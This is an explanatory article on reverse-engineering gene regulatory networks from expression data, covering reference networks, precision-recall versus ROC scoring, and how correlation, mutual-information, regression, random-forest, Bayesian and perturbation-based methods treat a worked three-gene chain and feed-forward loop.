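# Reverse-engineering gene regulatory networks from high-throughput data

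## Gene regulatory networks and how a reconstruction is scored

A gene regulatory network is a map of which genes control the activity of which others. Biologists can build such a map slowly, by disabling one gene at a time and watching what changes. Since the late 1990s, they have also measured the activity of thousands of genes at once, under many conditions, and tried to compute from the patterns which genes regulate which. This is called network inference or reverse-engineering. How well it works depends partly on the biology and partly on what counts as a correct answer.

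### From gene to protein to network

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein. *In Other Words* (2022), an explainer from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, describes how a cell reads a gene in two steps. In transcription, the enzyme RNA polymerase copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA). In translation, a ribosome reads the mRNA and builds the protein from amino acids. Biologists call the whole process gene expression. Almost every cell in a human body holds the full genome but expresses only a fraction of its genes at any time, which is why red blood cells make hemoglobin and other cells do not.

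Much of the control over gene expression comes from transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and either raise the activity of target genes (activators) or lower it (repressors). The classic example, described in the University of Minnesota's *Regulation of Gene Expression*, is the lac operon of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Three genes for digesting lactose sit side by side behind a single starting point for RNA polymerase. Without lactose, a repressor binds the DNA next to that starting point and blocks the polymerase. When lactose is present, it or a derivative binds to the repressor, which releases the DNA, and the polymerase transcribes all three genes.

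Transcription factors are proteins encoded by genes, and other transcription factors control those genes. The result is a network in which each gene is a node and each arrow from a regulator to its target is an edge. The arrows need a direction because A can control B without B affecting A. They should also show only direct regulation. If A switches on B and B switches on C, A influences C, but the map has no arrow from A to C. *Gene regulatory networks* (Maizels and Briscoe, 2026) presents the concept in this basic form; broader versions add signalling pathways or the folding of DNA.

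We can't read these arrows directly off the genome. Humans have an estimated 1,600 transcription factors, and in 2018 more than a quarter of them had no established binding motif, the short DNA pattern that a factor recognises. Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026), in *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, tested 332 of the putative and poorly characterised factors and found motifs for 177. Even when a factor's motif was known, the sites it occupied in their cells overlapped only partly with those other groups had found, mostly in other cell lines, because DNA packing and partner proteins also affect where it binds.

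Mapping a network entirely by experiment is hard because the number of possible wirings grows so quickly with the number of genes. A network of *n* genes has *n*² possible edges, if a gene may regulate itself, and therefore 2 to the power *n*² possible wirings. For ten genes, Maizels and Briscoe count 100 possible edges and more than 10³⁰ wirings, while deleting each gene in turn yields just 11 conditions to learn from (ten deletions plus the unaltered cell). Even if someone tested all 100 edges and was 95% sure of each, the chance that the whole map was right would be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

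Researchers hoped that the shortcut of inferring networks computationally would help them find drug targets. *Gene regulatory network inference* (Madhamshettiwar, Maetschke and colleagues, 2012) compared nine inference methods and then applied the approach to ovarian cancer to decide which targets deserved priority. *AI and computational methods for reconstructing cell-state-specific gene regulatory networks*, a 2026 review of work on cancer, cautions that a regulator with many connections is a poor target if losing it does nothing to the cell, and that a regulator that merely marks drug resistance calls for different action from one that drives it. Researchers also hoped to explain disease mechanisms, since a map could trace how a fault in one regulator spreads to genes several steps away. The most ambitious hope was a model that could predict what a cell will do after a proposed change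 to its genome. Maizels and Briscoe judge that statistical networks have succeeded in identifying important factors but fall short of explaining how genotype produces phenotype.

### What the measurements contain

Most expression data come from three technologies, all of which measure mRNA. A microarray is a chip covered with DNA probes. Material made from a sample's mRNA sticks to the matching probes, and the brightness of each spot indicates how much was there. RNA sequencing converts the mRNA to DNA, reads out fragments and counts how many came from each gene. In their ordinary "bulk" form, both methods pool many cells, so each value is an average over those cells. Single-cell RNA sequencing gives a separate profile for each cell. All three technologies produce a table with genes along one side and samples or cells along the other. One heavily used *E. coli* table covers 4,297 genes in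 805 samples.

Single-cell tables are full of zeros. A single cell contains so little mRNA that the chemistry often misses genes with moderate or low activity. A zero reading for a gene that was active is called a dropout, although *Statistics or biology*, a 2022 review of the controversy, notes that the literature has used the term ambiguously. Many other zeros occur because the gene was silent in that cell. How many zeros belong to each kind is in dispute. Choi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian model selection reveals biological origins of zero inflation in single-cell transcriptomics*, concluded that the excess of zeros comes mainly from biology rather than measurement. Bouland, Mahfouz and Reinders (2023), in *Consequences and opportunities arising due to sparser single-cell RNA-seq datasets*, observed that datasets seem to get sparser as the number of cells grows. Dropouts complicate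 network inference because two genes that rise and fall together will look unrelated if one drops out in some cells and the other in different ones.

A bigger limitation of all three technologies is that none directly shows whether a transcription factor protein is active or bound to a given piece of DNA. For example, lactose changes what the lac repressor protein does, but the amount of repressor mRNA need not change. In an expression table, the values for the three lactose genes would rise sharply while those for their regulator stayed flat.

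Even protein levels correlate only loosely with mRNA levels. *Discovery of paradoxical genes*, a 2025 review of gene expression in cancer, cites several studies with average correlations of around 0.4 to 0.6 between the two. To detect binding, biologists need a separate experiment, such as chromatin immunoprecipitation (ChIP), which pulls a chosen transcription factor out of the cell together with the DNA attached to it.

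### Co-expression and regulation

Two genes are co-expressed when their mRNA levels vary together across samples. Co-expression is symmetric, so it has no direction. If genes A and B are co-expressed, either may regulate the other, directly or through a third gene. Or something else may drive both, with neither affecting the other. If that driver is missing from the data, it is called a hidden common cause. The three lactose genes should be strongly co-expressed because the polymerase transcribes them together, but none of them regulates the others. The lac repressor regulates all three but has little or no co-expression with them.

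Larsen, Röttger and colleagues (2018), in *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data*, checked 4,503 experimentally supported interactions against the 805-sample table. The known regulator-target pairs had a mean correlation of 0.12, against 0.02 for all possible pairs. The mean was positive for repressors (0.10) as well as activators (0.14), although repressors would be expected to correlate negatively with their targets. Because other regulators acting on the same target could obscure the relationship, they also looked only at targets with one known regulator. The means rose to 0.19 for repressors and 0.20 for activators.

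They then counted the cases where no known regulator could explain a target gene's behavior. The real network produced 148,959 such inconsistencies. Randomly rewired networks had a median of 151,293. When the team kept the wiring but shuffled the expression profiles among the genes, the median was 148,584, slightly better than the real network.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect a causal relationship between the expression of transcription factors and that of their targets, which is a stronger claim than the evidence requires. The regulatory links rest on other experiments, and here a factor's mRNA level failed as a proxy for its activity. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a target may respond with a delay, the cell may activate the factor by modifying the protein, or the factor may need to bind a small molecule first. A low average also leaves room for a minority of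 strongly correlated pairs, which an inference method can use. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same *E. coli* compendium, finding that regulators and targets do tend to correlate in *E. coli*, though not in yeast. The two readings are compatible, since 0.12 against 0.02 is a weak tendency.

### The task and the reference network

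The usual task is to rank regulator-target pairs by confidence that a direct edge exists, given an expression table and a list of the genes thought to encode transcription factors. Algorithms differ in how they compute this confidence, but nearly all can produce such a ranking. In the DREAM5 challenge, one of a series of blind contests for inference methods, each team could submit up to 100,000 ranked edges per network. A ranking is more useful than a finished map because the user can decide where to cut it; for example, a laboratory that has the resources for twenty experiments can test the top twenty pairs.

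Scoring the list requires a reference network (often called a "gold standard"), the set of links that the scorers take as true. Whoever writes a simulation already knows its links, but a reference network for a living cell has to be assembled from experiments. The best-known collection is RegulonDB, whose curators have gathered findings on *E. coli* from the literature for about 30 years. *Flexible gold standards for transcription factor regulatory interactions in Escherichia coli K-12* (Lara, Gama-Castro and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new entry needs evidence both that the factor binds near the start of the gene and that the factor's presence or absence changes the gene's activity. Binding alone is not enough, because genome-wide methods find many binding sites and only a few of them have evidence of any regulatory role.

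The curators also grade each interaction as weak, strong or confirmed. Evidence that a purified protein binds to the DNA counts as strong by itself, whereas evidence from a genome-wide binding assay counts as weak until an independent method gives the same result. By 2024 the collection held 5,446 interactions, of which 3,912 were strong or confirmed.

*An Evaluation of Active Learning Causal Discovery Methods* uses a yeast reference built in a similar way. It includes only the links that appear both in a set of 1,484 gene-deletion experiments and in binding data for 203 transcription factors. This leaves 1,083 edges between 114 factors and 5,395 genes, or about one edge for every 570 candidate pairs.

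These references are incomplete. Marbach and colleagues used 2,066 well-supported *E. coli* interactions as the truth and treated all other pairs as false, so a method lost points for finding a real edge that had not yet been discovered. They reduced this problem by ignoring predictions about genes with no known interactions, but measured precision for the remaining genes is still probably too low, by an unknown amount. A reference can also be unfair by including true edges that left no trace in the data. If none of the samples contained lactose, no algorithm could be expected to find the lac repressor's targets.

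### Precision, recall and the two curves

Cut the ranked list at some point and accept everything above the cut. Each candidate pair is now a true positive (accepted, and in the reference), a false positive (accepted, but not in the reference), a false negative (rejected, though in the reference) or a true negative. Three ratios follow:

- Precision is the share of accepted edges that are true: TP / (TP + FP).
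- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of true edges that the method accepted: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of false pairs that the method accepted: FP / (FP + TN).

Precision is the fraction of predicted edges that are true, while the false positive rate is the fraction of false pairs that a method wrongly accepts. In a sparse network, a method can have a low false positive rate and still have very low precision. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 candidate pairs are true edges, and that a method finds 80% of the true edges and wrongly accepts 5% of the false pairs. It then predicts 800 true edges and 49,950 false ones, so its precision is about 1.6%.

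| | True edges | False pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Rejected | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

A test with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate can still have low precision. In this example, it returns a network of 50,750 edges, of which only 800 are real, so its precision is about 1.6%. Someone who picked accepted edges at random to check in the laboratory would do more than 60 experiments, on average, for each success.

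Any single cut is arbitrary, so scorers move it down the whole list one edge at a time and plot the ratios at each step. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false pair. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it, AUPR, is also 1 for a perfect ranking, but for a random one it is roughly the share of candidate pairs that are true, which is 0.001 in the example.

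The example's cut alone does not determine AUROC or AUPR, because both also depend on how the pairs are ordered on each side of it. If the order is random within the accepted pairs and within the rejected pairs, the list has an AUROC of 0.875, which would pass for a strong result in many fields, but an AUPR of about 0.013.

AUROC is high because the horizontal axis of the ROC curve covers all 999,000 false pairs, so 49,950 mistakes take up only a twentieth of its width. To reach a precision of 50% while keeping its 800 true edges, the method could include at most 800 false ones, a false positive rate of 0.08%. The predictions a biologist could comfortably use are therefore all at the far left of the plot, and most of the area under the curve comes from parts of the ranking that nobody would act on.

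*minet* (2008), which describes a software package for network inference, warns that ROC curves can make a method look better than it is when true edges are rare, as they are in gene networks. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024) defends ROC curves, arguing mainly that they do not depend on how rare the true cases are, so random guessing always scores 0.5 and scores from different datasets share a baseline. That is correct, and AUPR lacks this property. If the invented network had 10,000 true edges instead of 1,000, the same method with the same two error rates would return 8,000 true edges and 49,500 false ones. Precision would rise to about 14% with no improvement in the method, while AUROC would stay at 0.875.

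AUROC is therefore a fair measure of whether a ranking contains information, but a poor guide to whether the resulting network is mostly right. Precision and AUPR are better measures of that, always compared with what chance would give on the same network. In the example, the method's precision of 1.6% is about 16 times the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so its ranking contains real information about the cell, even though more than 98% of the edges it accepts are wrong.

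## How inference methods turn expression data into a network

To rank regulator-target pairs, a method needs a score for each pair that tends to be high when the regulator acts directly on the target and low otherwise. An expression table contains only mRNA levels, so every method computes its score from some pattern in those levels. The score can be misleading when the same pattern arises without a direct link.

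One of the earliest algorithms, REVEAL (1998), treated each gene as either on or off. From a record of successive states, it searched for the smallest set of genes whose states at one moment fully determined a given gene's state at the next. Most later methods use measured expression levels instead, but they still face a shortage of data. Linde, Schulze and colleagues (2015) point out in *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* that a typical study has thousands of genes and only tens to hundreds of samples, so many different networks can fit the same data equally well. Each family of methods adds assumptions to narrow the choice.

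A three-gene example shows most of the differences between the families. The first version is a chain in which A activates B and B activates C, with no direct link from A to C. Its equations are B = 0.8A + noise and C = 0.8B + noise. In the second version, which biologists call a feed-forward loop, A also acts on C directly, and the equation for C becomes C = 0.3A + 0.5B + noise. In both versions, every gene's level is scaled to mean zero and variance one, and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). The numbers below are for unlimited samples unless a sample size is given.

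### Correlation and partial correlation

The simplest score is the Pearson correlation *r*, the covariance of two genes' expression levels divided by the product of their standard deviations. A positive *r* suggests activation, and a negative *r* suggests repression. Using *r* to find regulatory links assumes that the expression levels of regulators and their targets are roughly linearly related, and that those of other pairs are not.

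The second assumption fails in the chain. A and B correlate at 0.8, as do B and C, so A and C correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Any threshold below 0.64 adds a false link between A and C, while a higher one would discard weaker but real links elsewhere. In the feed-forward loop, where the A–C link is real, A and C correlate at 0.70. The values 0.64 and 0.70 alone aren't enough to tell which link is direct.

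Partial correlation deals with this by holding other genes constant. To find the partial correlation of A and C given B, predict A from B with a straight line, predict C from B in the same way, and correlate what is left over. This works out as:

r(AC given B) = [r(AC) − r(AB) × r(BC)] / √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)]

In the chain, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the false link disappears. In the feed-forward loop, the numerator is 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.108, which gives a partial correlation of 0.27, so the real link stays.

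Gaussian graphical models estimate the correlation between each pair of genes given all the other measured genes, and draw an edge wherever it is not zero. In *Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods*, Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues (2010) call these models often very effective, but note that they assume Gaussian data, and hence linear relationships, and that their edges have no direction.

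Methods based on partial correlation need a lot of data. Even with three genes, an experimenter would need about 55 samples for a 50% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.27 at the usual 5% significance level. When genes outnumber samples, the calculation has no unique answer without a further assumption, usually that most partial correlations are zero. *Systems Biology Approach to the Dissection of the Complexity of Regulatory Networks*, a study of gene regulation in the pig's heart and circulation, notes that Gaussian graphical models work poorly with thousands of genes and few replicates.

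Holding a gene constant can also create a false link between two other genes. Suppose genes A and B are independent and both activate C, with C = 0.6A + 0.6B + noise. The correlation between A and B is zero, but their partial correlation given C is −0.56, because among samples with the same level of C, those with more A tend to have less B. A Gaussian graphical model therefore tends to join two regulators merely because they share a target.

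### Mutual information, CLR and ARACNE

Correlation can miss a strong relationship that does not follow a straight line. If a target is active at middling levels of its regulator and silent at both extremes, *r* may be close to zero. Mutual information covers such cases. It rests on entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), a measure of how uncertain a gene's level is. The mutual information of two genes is the reduction in uncertainty about one that comes from knowing the other:

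I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Mutual information is zero only if the two genes are statistically independent. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For Gaussian data, it depends only on the correlation *r*, through I = −½ ln(1 − r²), so in the example it carries no more information than *r* does.

| | Chain: A–B | Chain: B–C | Chain: A–C | Loop: A–B | Loop: B–C | Loop: A–C |
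|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Partial correlation given the third gene | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The simplest method based on mutual information, the relevance network, draws an edge between two genes whenever their mutual information exceeds a threshold. Like correlation, it can link genes that are only indirectly related. Its edges have no sign, and they have no direction because I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X). In practice, users supply the direction with a list of transcription factors. If only one gene in a pair is on the list, the edge points from that gene to the other. The list doesn't help when both genes are transcription factors.

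Faith, Hayete and colleagues (2007), in *Large-Scale Mapping and Validation of Escherichia coli Transcriptional Regulation*, introduced a correction called CLR (context likelihood of relatedness). Their target was the "promiscuous" gene, which varies weakly with a large number of others. This can happen because the samples cover some conditions much more heavily than others, or because laboratories process their microarrays differently. CLR compares each pair's mutual information with the background for the two genes involved. For gene *i* it computes

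z(i) = max(0, [I(i;j) − μ(i)] / σ(i))

where μ(i) and σ(i) are the mean and standard deviation of gene *i*'s mutual information with all genes. It does the same for gene *j* and scores the pair as √(z(i)² + z(j)²). The assumption is that gene networks are sparse, so most of a gene's mutual information values reflect background and not regulation.

Suppose that each of the three genes in the chain belongs to a larger dataset and has background mutual information with a mean of 0.06 nats and a standard deviation of 0.10. The two real links then score 6.4 and the false A–C link scores 2.8. If A instead shares information with many genes, raising its background mean to 0.26, the A–C score falls to 2.0 and the A–B score to 5.1. CLR ranks the false link well below the real ones in both cases, but it doesn't test whether B accounts for the false link, so an indirect link between two genes with low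 background mutual information can still outrank a weak direct one.

No correction of this kind helps if a regulator hardly varied in the samples. CLR found nearly all the known targets of Lrp, a regulator of several biosynthetic pathways in *E. coli*, when Faith and colleagues included cultures grown in minimal medium, but none when they left those cultures out. They also found that 60 microarrays chosen for diversity worked about as well as their full set of 445.

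In *ARACNE*, Margolin, Nemenman and colleagues aimed to remove indirect links. Their algorithm first estimates the mutual information of every pair of genes. Because a finite sample gives even unrelated genes a positive estimate, it shuffles the data to find out how large such chance values can be, and discards pairs below a threshold. It then examines every group of three genes that are all still linked to one another and marks the weakest of the three links for removal. It checks every group, even if some of the links are already marked, so the order of checking doesn't affect the result.

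The justification is the data processing inequality: if A and C interact only through B, then I(A;C) cannot exceed the smaller of I(A;B) and I(B;C). An indirect link is therefore the weakest in its triangle, or tied for weakest. In the chain, the three values are 0.51, 0.51 and 0.26, and ARACNE correctly drops A–C. But a direct link can also be the weakest in its triangle. In the feed-forward loop, the values are 0.51, 0.40 and 0.34, so ARACNE again drops A–C, even though that link is real.

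Users can relax the rule by setting a tolerance, which keeps the weakest link if it is close in strength to the next weakest. Margolin and colleagues recommend tolerances below 15%. In the feed-forward loop, A–C is 15.1% weaker than B–C, so ARACNE would delete A–C at any recommended tolerance.

Margolin and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They proved that ARACNE recovers the network exactly if the mutual information values are free of error, all interactions are pairwise and the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops. They also showed that with zero tolerance it removes the weakest edge from every three-gene loop. They argued that influence fades over several noisy steps, so real networks should be close to trees locally. This is a reasonable argument about false links, but it doesn't address the possible removal of the direct link in a feed-forward loop. Jang, Margolin and Califano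 (2013) later extended the pruning in *hARACNe* with higher-order versions of the inequality.

A related method, MRNET, produces the same error through a different calculation. *minet* describes MRNET as picking regulators for each target one at a time, scoring each candidate by its mutual information with the target minus its average mutual information with the regulators already picked. For target C, it picks B first. A then scores 0.26 − 0.51 = −0.25 in the chain and 0.34 − 0.51 = −0.17 in the feed-forward loop. Both scores are negative, so MRNET rejects A in both cases. C's scores as a candidate regulator of A are also negative.

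All the methods in this family look at genes two at a time, so they cannot find a target that depends only on a combination of regulators. If genes A and B are each active half the time, independently, and C is active when exactly one of them is, then C has zero mutual information with either A or B alone. Researchers accept this limitation because measuring the effects of combinations takes more samples. Margolin and colleagues estimate that a pairwise relationship requires around 100 samples and a three-way relationship about ten times as many.

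### Sparse regression with resampling

Instead of scoring pairs separately, regression considers all of a target's candidate regulators together. For each target gene *g*, it models expression as a weighted sum over transcription factors *t*:

X(g) = Σ β(t,g) X(t) + noise

A non-zero coefficient β(t,g) is evidence for an edge from *t* to *g*. When C is the target, A and B have coefficients of 0 and 0.8 in the chain, and 0.3 and 0.5 in the feed-forward loop. With unlimited data, regression therefore gets both versions right, as partial correlation does.

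With real data there may be more candidate regulators than samples, and then infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly. The lasso gets round this by assuming that each gene has few regulators. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

½ × (mean squared error) + λ × Σ |β(t,g)|

The second term penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The user chooses λ, which controls how many regulators remain in the model. In the chain, A's coefficient for C is zero at every λ. In the feed-forward loop, the lasso keeps both regulators if λ is below 0.54, only B if it is between 0.54 and 0.74, and neither above that. A large enough λ therefore removes the real link from A to C, as ARACNE does.

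When regulators correlate with each other, the selection also becomes unstable. *TIGRESS* (Haury, Mordelet and colleagues, 2012) uses least angle regression (LARS), a close relative of the lasso that adds regulators one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the target. In the feed-forward loop, B should come first, since its correlation with C is 0.74 and A's is 0.70. With 50 samples, though, A would come first by chance about a quarter of the time, and a single run would not show how close the two were.

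TIGRESS addresses this by repeating the selection many times on altered data, a technique called stability selection. In each round it randomly splits the samples into two halves, multiplies each candidate regulator's values by random weights, and runs LARS for *L* steps on each half. It then calculates how often each transcription factor was selected in the first step, within the first two steps, and so on up to *L* steps, and averages these frequencies into a score. In an example from Haury and colleagues, LARS selected one factor first in 57% of runs and within the first two steps in 81%, so its score with *L* = 2 would be 0.69.

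The variation between repeated runs is informative. With 50 samples in each half, LARS would pick A as C's first regulator in roughly a quarter of runs in the feed-forward loop, but in fewer than 1% in the chain. For any target, the scores of all candidate regulators add up to (L + 1)/2, so the total is the same for a gene with no detectable regulator as for a gene with several. Haury and colleagues consider this an advantage because it puts all targets on the same scale, but it also means that targets without detectable regulators can contribute false edges.

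The whole family still handles correlated regulators poorly. In the DREAM5 contest, Marbach and colleagues found that sparse regression and Bayesian networks did better on chains, while correlation and mutual-information methods did better on feed-forward loops. They explain that the first group tends to select regulators that contribute independently to a target, and in a feed-forward loop one regulator controls the other. This doesn't necessarily contradict the three-gene example, where regression handled the loop correctly and ARACNE did not, because that example has unlimited data and only two candidate regulators. ARACNE was also just one of five mutual-information methods in the contest.

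Regression scores also look more directional than they are. Suppose all three genes in the chain are transcription factors, so each could regulate the others. Predicting A from B and C gives B a coefficient of 0.8. Predicting B from A and C gives A and C coefficients of 0.49 each, because C is as informative about B as A is. Ranking edges by coefficient therefore puts the false edge B→A above the true edge A→B.

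### Random forests

A weighted sum cannot represent a gene that responds only above a threshold, or only when two regulators are present together. GENIE3, developed by Huynh-Thu and colleagues, still predicts each gene from the others but replaces the sum with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Each tree repeatedly splits the samples in two by a test on one regulator, such as whether A is above 1.2. It chooses the test that makes the target's level as uniform as possible within the two resulting groups. If a split divides a set of samples S into S₁ and S₂, the regulator used for it earns

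#S × Var(S) − #S₁ × Var(S₁) − #S₂ × Var(S₂)

where # is the number of samples and Var the variance of the target's level. GENIE3 adds up a regulator's earnings within each tree, averages them over 1,000 trees, and uses the result as the score of the edge. A regulator's total can't exceed the target's variance, so genes that vary a lot would dominate the list. Huynh-Thu and colleagues avoid this by scaling every gene to unit variance first.

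The method assumes little about the form of regulation except that each gene's expression level is some function of its direct regulators' levels, plus noise. It allows feedback loops, but its scores are unsigned, so they do not distinguish activators from repressors.

Each tree in the forest uses a random resample of the data, and each split may choose only from a random subset of the regulators. These random subsets can let indirect links through. In the chain, B predicts C better than A does, but when B is not in the subset, the tree may have to use A, which raises the score of a direct link from A to C that does not exist. The output edges have direction, but the problem with A and B in the previous example applies here too. Huynh-Thu and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of data they used, in which all genes vary slightly at once, is less informative about direction than data from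 knockouts or time series.

GENIE3 and its faster successor, GRNBoost2, are still among the most popular methods. GRNBoost2 builds its trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the one before. *From binding to networks*, a review of methods for plant research, describes how GENIE3 used 850 public RNA-sequencing samples to predict 79 targets of NAM-A1, a regulator of ageing in wheat.

Neither method provides a cutoff for the ranked list. Woller, Martini and colleagues argue in *SignifiKANTE* (2026) that the usual arbitrary cutoffs let in many false edges. One remedy is to shuffle a target's values across the samples, refit the model, and count how often a regulator scores as highly by chance. This requires at least 1,000 refits for each of 15,000 to 20,000 genes. On 30 human tissue datasets, the full calculation took two weeks even with heavy parallel computing.

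Woller and colleagues cut the computing time to hours by sorting genes into as few as ten groups with similar distributions and doing the shuffling for one representative per group in each round. This works because only the distribution of a gene's values matters once they are shuffled, so two genes with the same set of values in a different order have the same chance scores. With 100 groups, the results agreed with a full calculation about as well as two full calculations agreed with each other. A low P-value from this test still does not show that a link is direct. Shuffling C's values destroys its relationship with both A and B, so the link between A and C could pass the test even in the chain.

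### Bayesian networks

The methods so far build a network out of separate scores for pairs or targets. A Bayesian network instead describes the joint probability of all the genes' levels at once. Its graph has an arrow into each gene from its "parents", and the joint probability is a product with one factor for each gene:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

For the chain A → B → C, the joint probability is P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B). For the feed-forward loop, which adds an arrow from A to C, it is P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B). The missing arrow in the chain means that A provides no further information about C once B is known.

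Friedman, Linial and colleagues (2000), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Analyze Expression Data*, were among the first to apply this to microarrays. They score a graph G by its probability given the data D:

score(G) = log P(D | G) + log P(G) + constant

P(D | G) averages over all possible strengths of the arrows, so an extra arrow raises the score only if it improves the fit enough. In the feed-forward loop, the arrow from A to C would typically raise the score once there were roughly fifty samples.

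No known algorithm finds the best graph quickly in every case, so Friedman and colleagues' program starts from some graph, adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time, and keeps the changes that improve the graph. To shrink the search, it allows each gene only a short list of candidate parents, which it revises as it goes. Even so, the method scales badly. When Faith and colleagues tried publicly available Bayesian network programs on 4,345 *E. coli* genes, some crashed and the others had produced no network after several weeks. They then wrote their own version, which allowed at most two regulators per gene.

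Friedman and colleagues analysed 800 genes whose activity changes during the yeast cell cycle, using 76 measurements. That is too few to identify one best graph, so they repeated the search on 200 resampled versions of the data. Their confidence in a feature, such as a direct connection between two genes, was the fraction of the resulting graphs that contained it. To check these confidence values, they shuffled each gene's values separately, which removes all real relationships between genes. In the shuffled data, no feature had a confidence above 0.8 when expression was simplified to low, normal or high, and none had a confidence above 0.3 with a linear model.

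In Friedman and colleagues' network, the gene CLN2 had strong connections to SVS1 and several other genes, which were not connected to one another. CLN2 accounted for the correlations between them, just as B accounts for the correlation between A and C. But CLN2 encodes a cyclin, a protein that helps drive the cell cycle by activating an enzyme. A cyclin is not a transcription factor, so it would be a mistake to read CLN2's "direct" connections as direct regulation. They must run through proteins that the microarrays did not measure. Friedman and colleagues allow for this possibility and treat the arrows as indications of causation rather than evidence for it.

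The arrows in a Bayesian network can be read as causes only if no hidden common cause drives several of the measured genes. Even then, some pairs of graphs, such as A→B and B→A, fit any data equally well. The product formula for the joint probability also rules out cycles, although feedback is common in cells. Dynamic Bayesian networks can represent feedback by letting genes at one time point influence genes at the next, but they need time-series data.

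### Equations fitted to perturbations

Another approach is to model how the cell changes. Gardner and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring Genetic Networks and Identifying Compound Mode of Action via Expression Profiling*, start from the equation

dx/dt = Ax + u

Here *x* lists how far each gene's mRNA is from its normal level, *u* is the outside influence on each mRNA's production, and *A* is a table of each gene's effect on every other. The true equations are surely nonlinear, but a linear version approximates them fairly well for small changes around a steady state.

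If the experimenter applies a constant push and waits for the cell to settle, *dx/dt* is zero and *Ax* = −*u*. The experimenter knows *u* and measures *x*, so with as many different pushes as genes, and no noise, the equations determine *A* completely.

In the chain, if each gene's mRNA decays at rate 1, a unit push on A raises the levels of A, B and C by 1, 0.8 and 0.64. A unit push on B raises them by 0, 1 and 0.8, and one on C by 0, 0 and 1. Solving for the matrix *A* gives an effect of 0.8 from A to B, 0.8 from B to C, and zero from A to C. In the feed-forward loop, the same three experiments give effects of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The method therefore recovers both versions, including the direction of every arrow, because pushing B changes C but not A.

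Gardner and colleagues tried this on nine genes of the SOS response, which *E. coli* uses to repair damaged DNA. They overexpressed each gene in turn, waited about five and a half hours, and measured all nine mRNAs. The average measurement error was 68% of the average change. To compensate for this noise, they assumed that each gene has at most *k* regulators. For each gene, they fitted every combination of *k* regulators and kept the one with the smallest error.

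The resulting model correctly identified *recA* and *lexA* as the main regulators, with *recA* raising the activity of *lexA* and *lexA* lowering that of *recA*. It also worked in reverse to find where a drug acts. The drug's initial effect can be calculated as u = −Ax, where *x* is the set of expression changes after treatment. Mitomycin C, a drug that damages DNA, raised the activity of all nine genes. The analysis correctly identified *recA* as the source of these changes, and also identified *umuDC* with less confidence. This is a good result for such noisy data, but the circuit was small and well studied.

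The entries in *A* are net effects between mRNAs, and these effects may pass through proteins or genes outside the model. Gardner and colleagues suspect that such indirect effects explain some of the apparent false links involving three of the nine genes. Trying all combinations of regulators also becomes impossible for larger networks. With five regulators per gene, nine genes allow 126 combinations for each target, while the 4,297 genes in the *E. coli* table mentioned earlier would allow about 10¹⁶.

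Methods for ordinary expression data are similar to this one, though less obviously so. *Inference of Genetic Networks from Pseudo Time Series of Single-cell Gene Expression* derives GENIE3 from a similar equation, in which a gene's mRNA level X changes at a rate F(other genes) − βX. At steady state this rate is zero, so X = F(other genes)/β, which is the function GENIE3's forest learns. GENIE3 lacks the known push *u*, which determined the direction of the arrows in the example.

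### Binding motifs, open chromatin and neural networks

Later methods add evidence other than expression data. If A regulates C directly, the DNA near C should usually contain A's binding motif. In the three-gene example, checking for this motif would help distinguish the feed-forward loop, where A regulates C directly, from the chain, where it does not. A motif also indicates the direction of regulation, since A's motif near B is evidence that A regulates B, not that B regulates A.

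Faith and colleagues used motifs to check CLR's predictions. For 61 *E. coli* transcription factors with enough predicted targets, they searched about 150 bases upstream of each target for a shared pattern. They found a significant one for 28 factors. Of these, 13 had a known motif, and for seven the known motif was among the ten best matches. Some of the failures had a biological explanation. When several factors regulate the same genes, the search tends to pick up the strongest motif.

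Motifs are short, so they also occur by chance in many places where the transcription factor never binds. Chromatin accessibility data help rule out some of these sites. ATAC-seq identifies DNA that is open rather than tightly packed in a given cell type, and a motif in closed DNA is less likely to be bound. A motif in open DNA may still be unoccupied, or occupied by a different factor with a similar motif.

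Some methods now combine gene expression and chromatin accessibility measured in single cells. Hegde, Nguyen and Cheng (2025), in *Machine learning methods for gene regulatory network inference*, describe DeepMAPS, which builds a graph connecting cells to their active genes. A neural network then learns how important each gene is to each cell. To link regulators to their targets, DeepMAPS uses databases of known regulation, so part of its network reflects earlier findings. It is hard to say how much of such a network comes from the new data.

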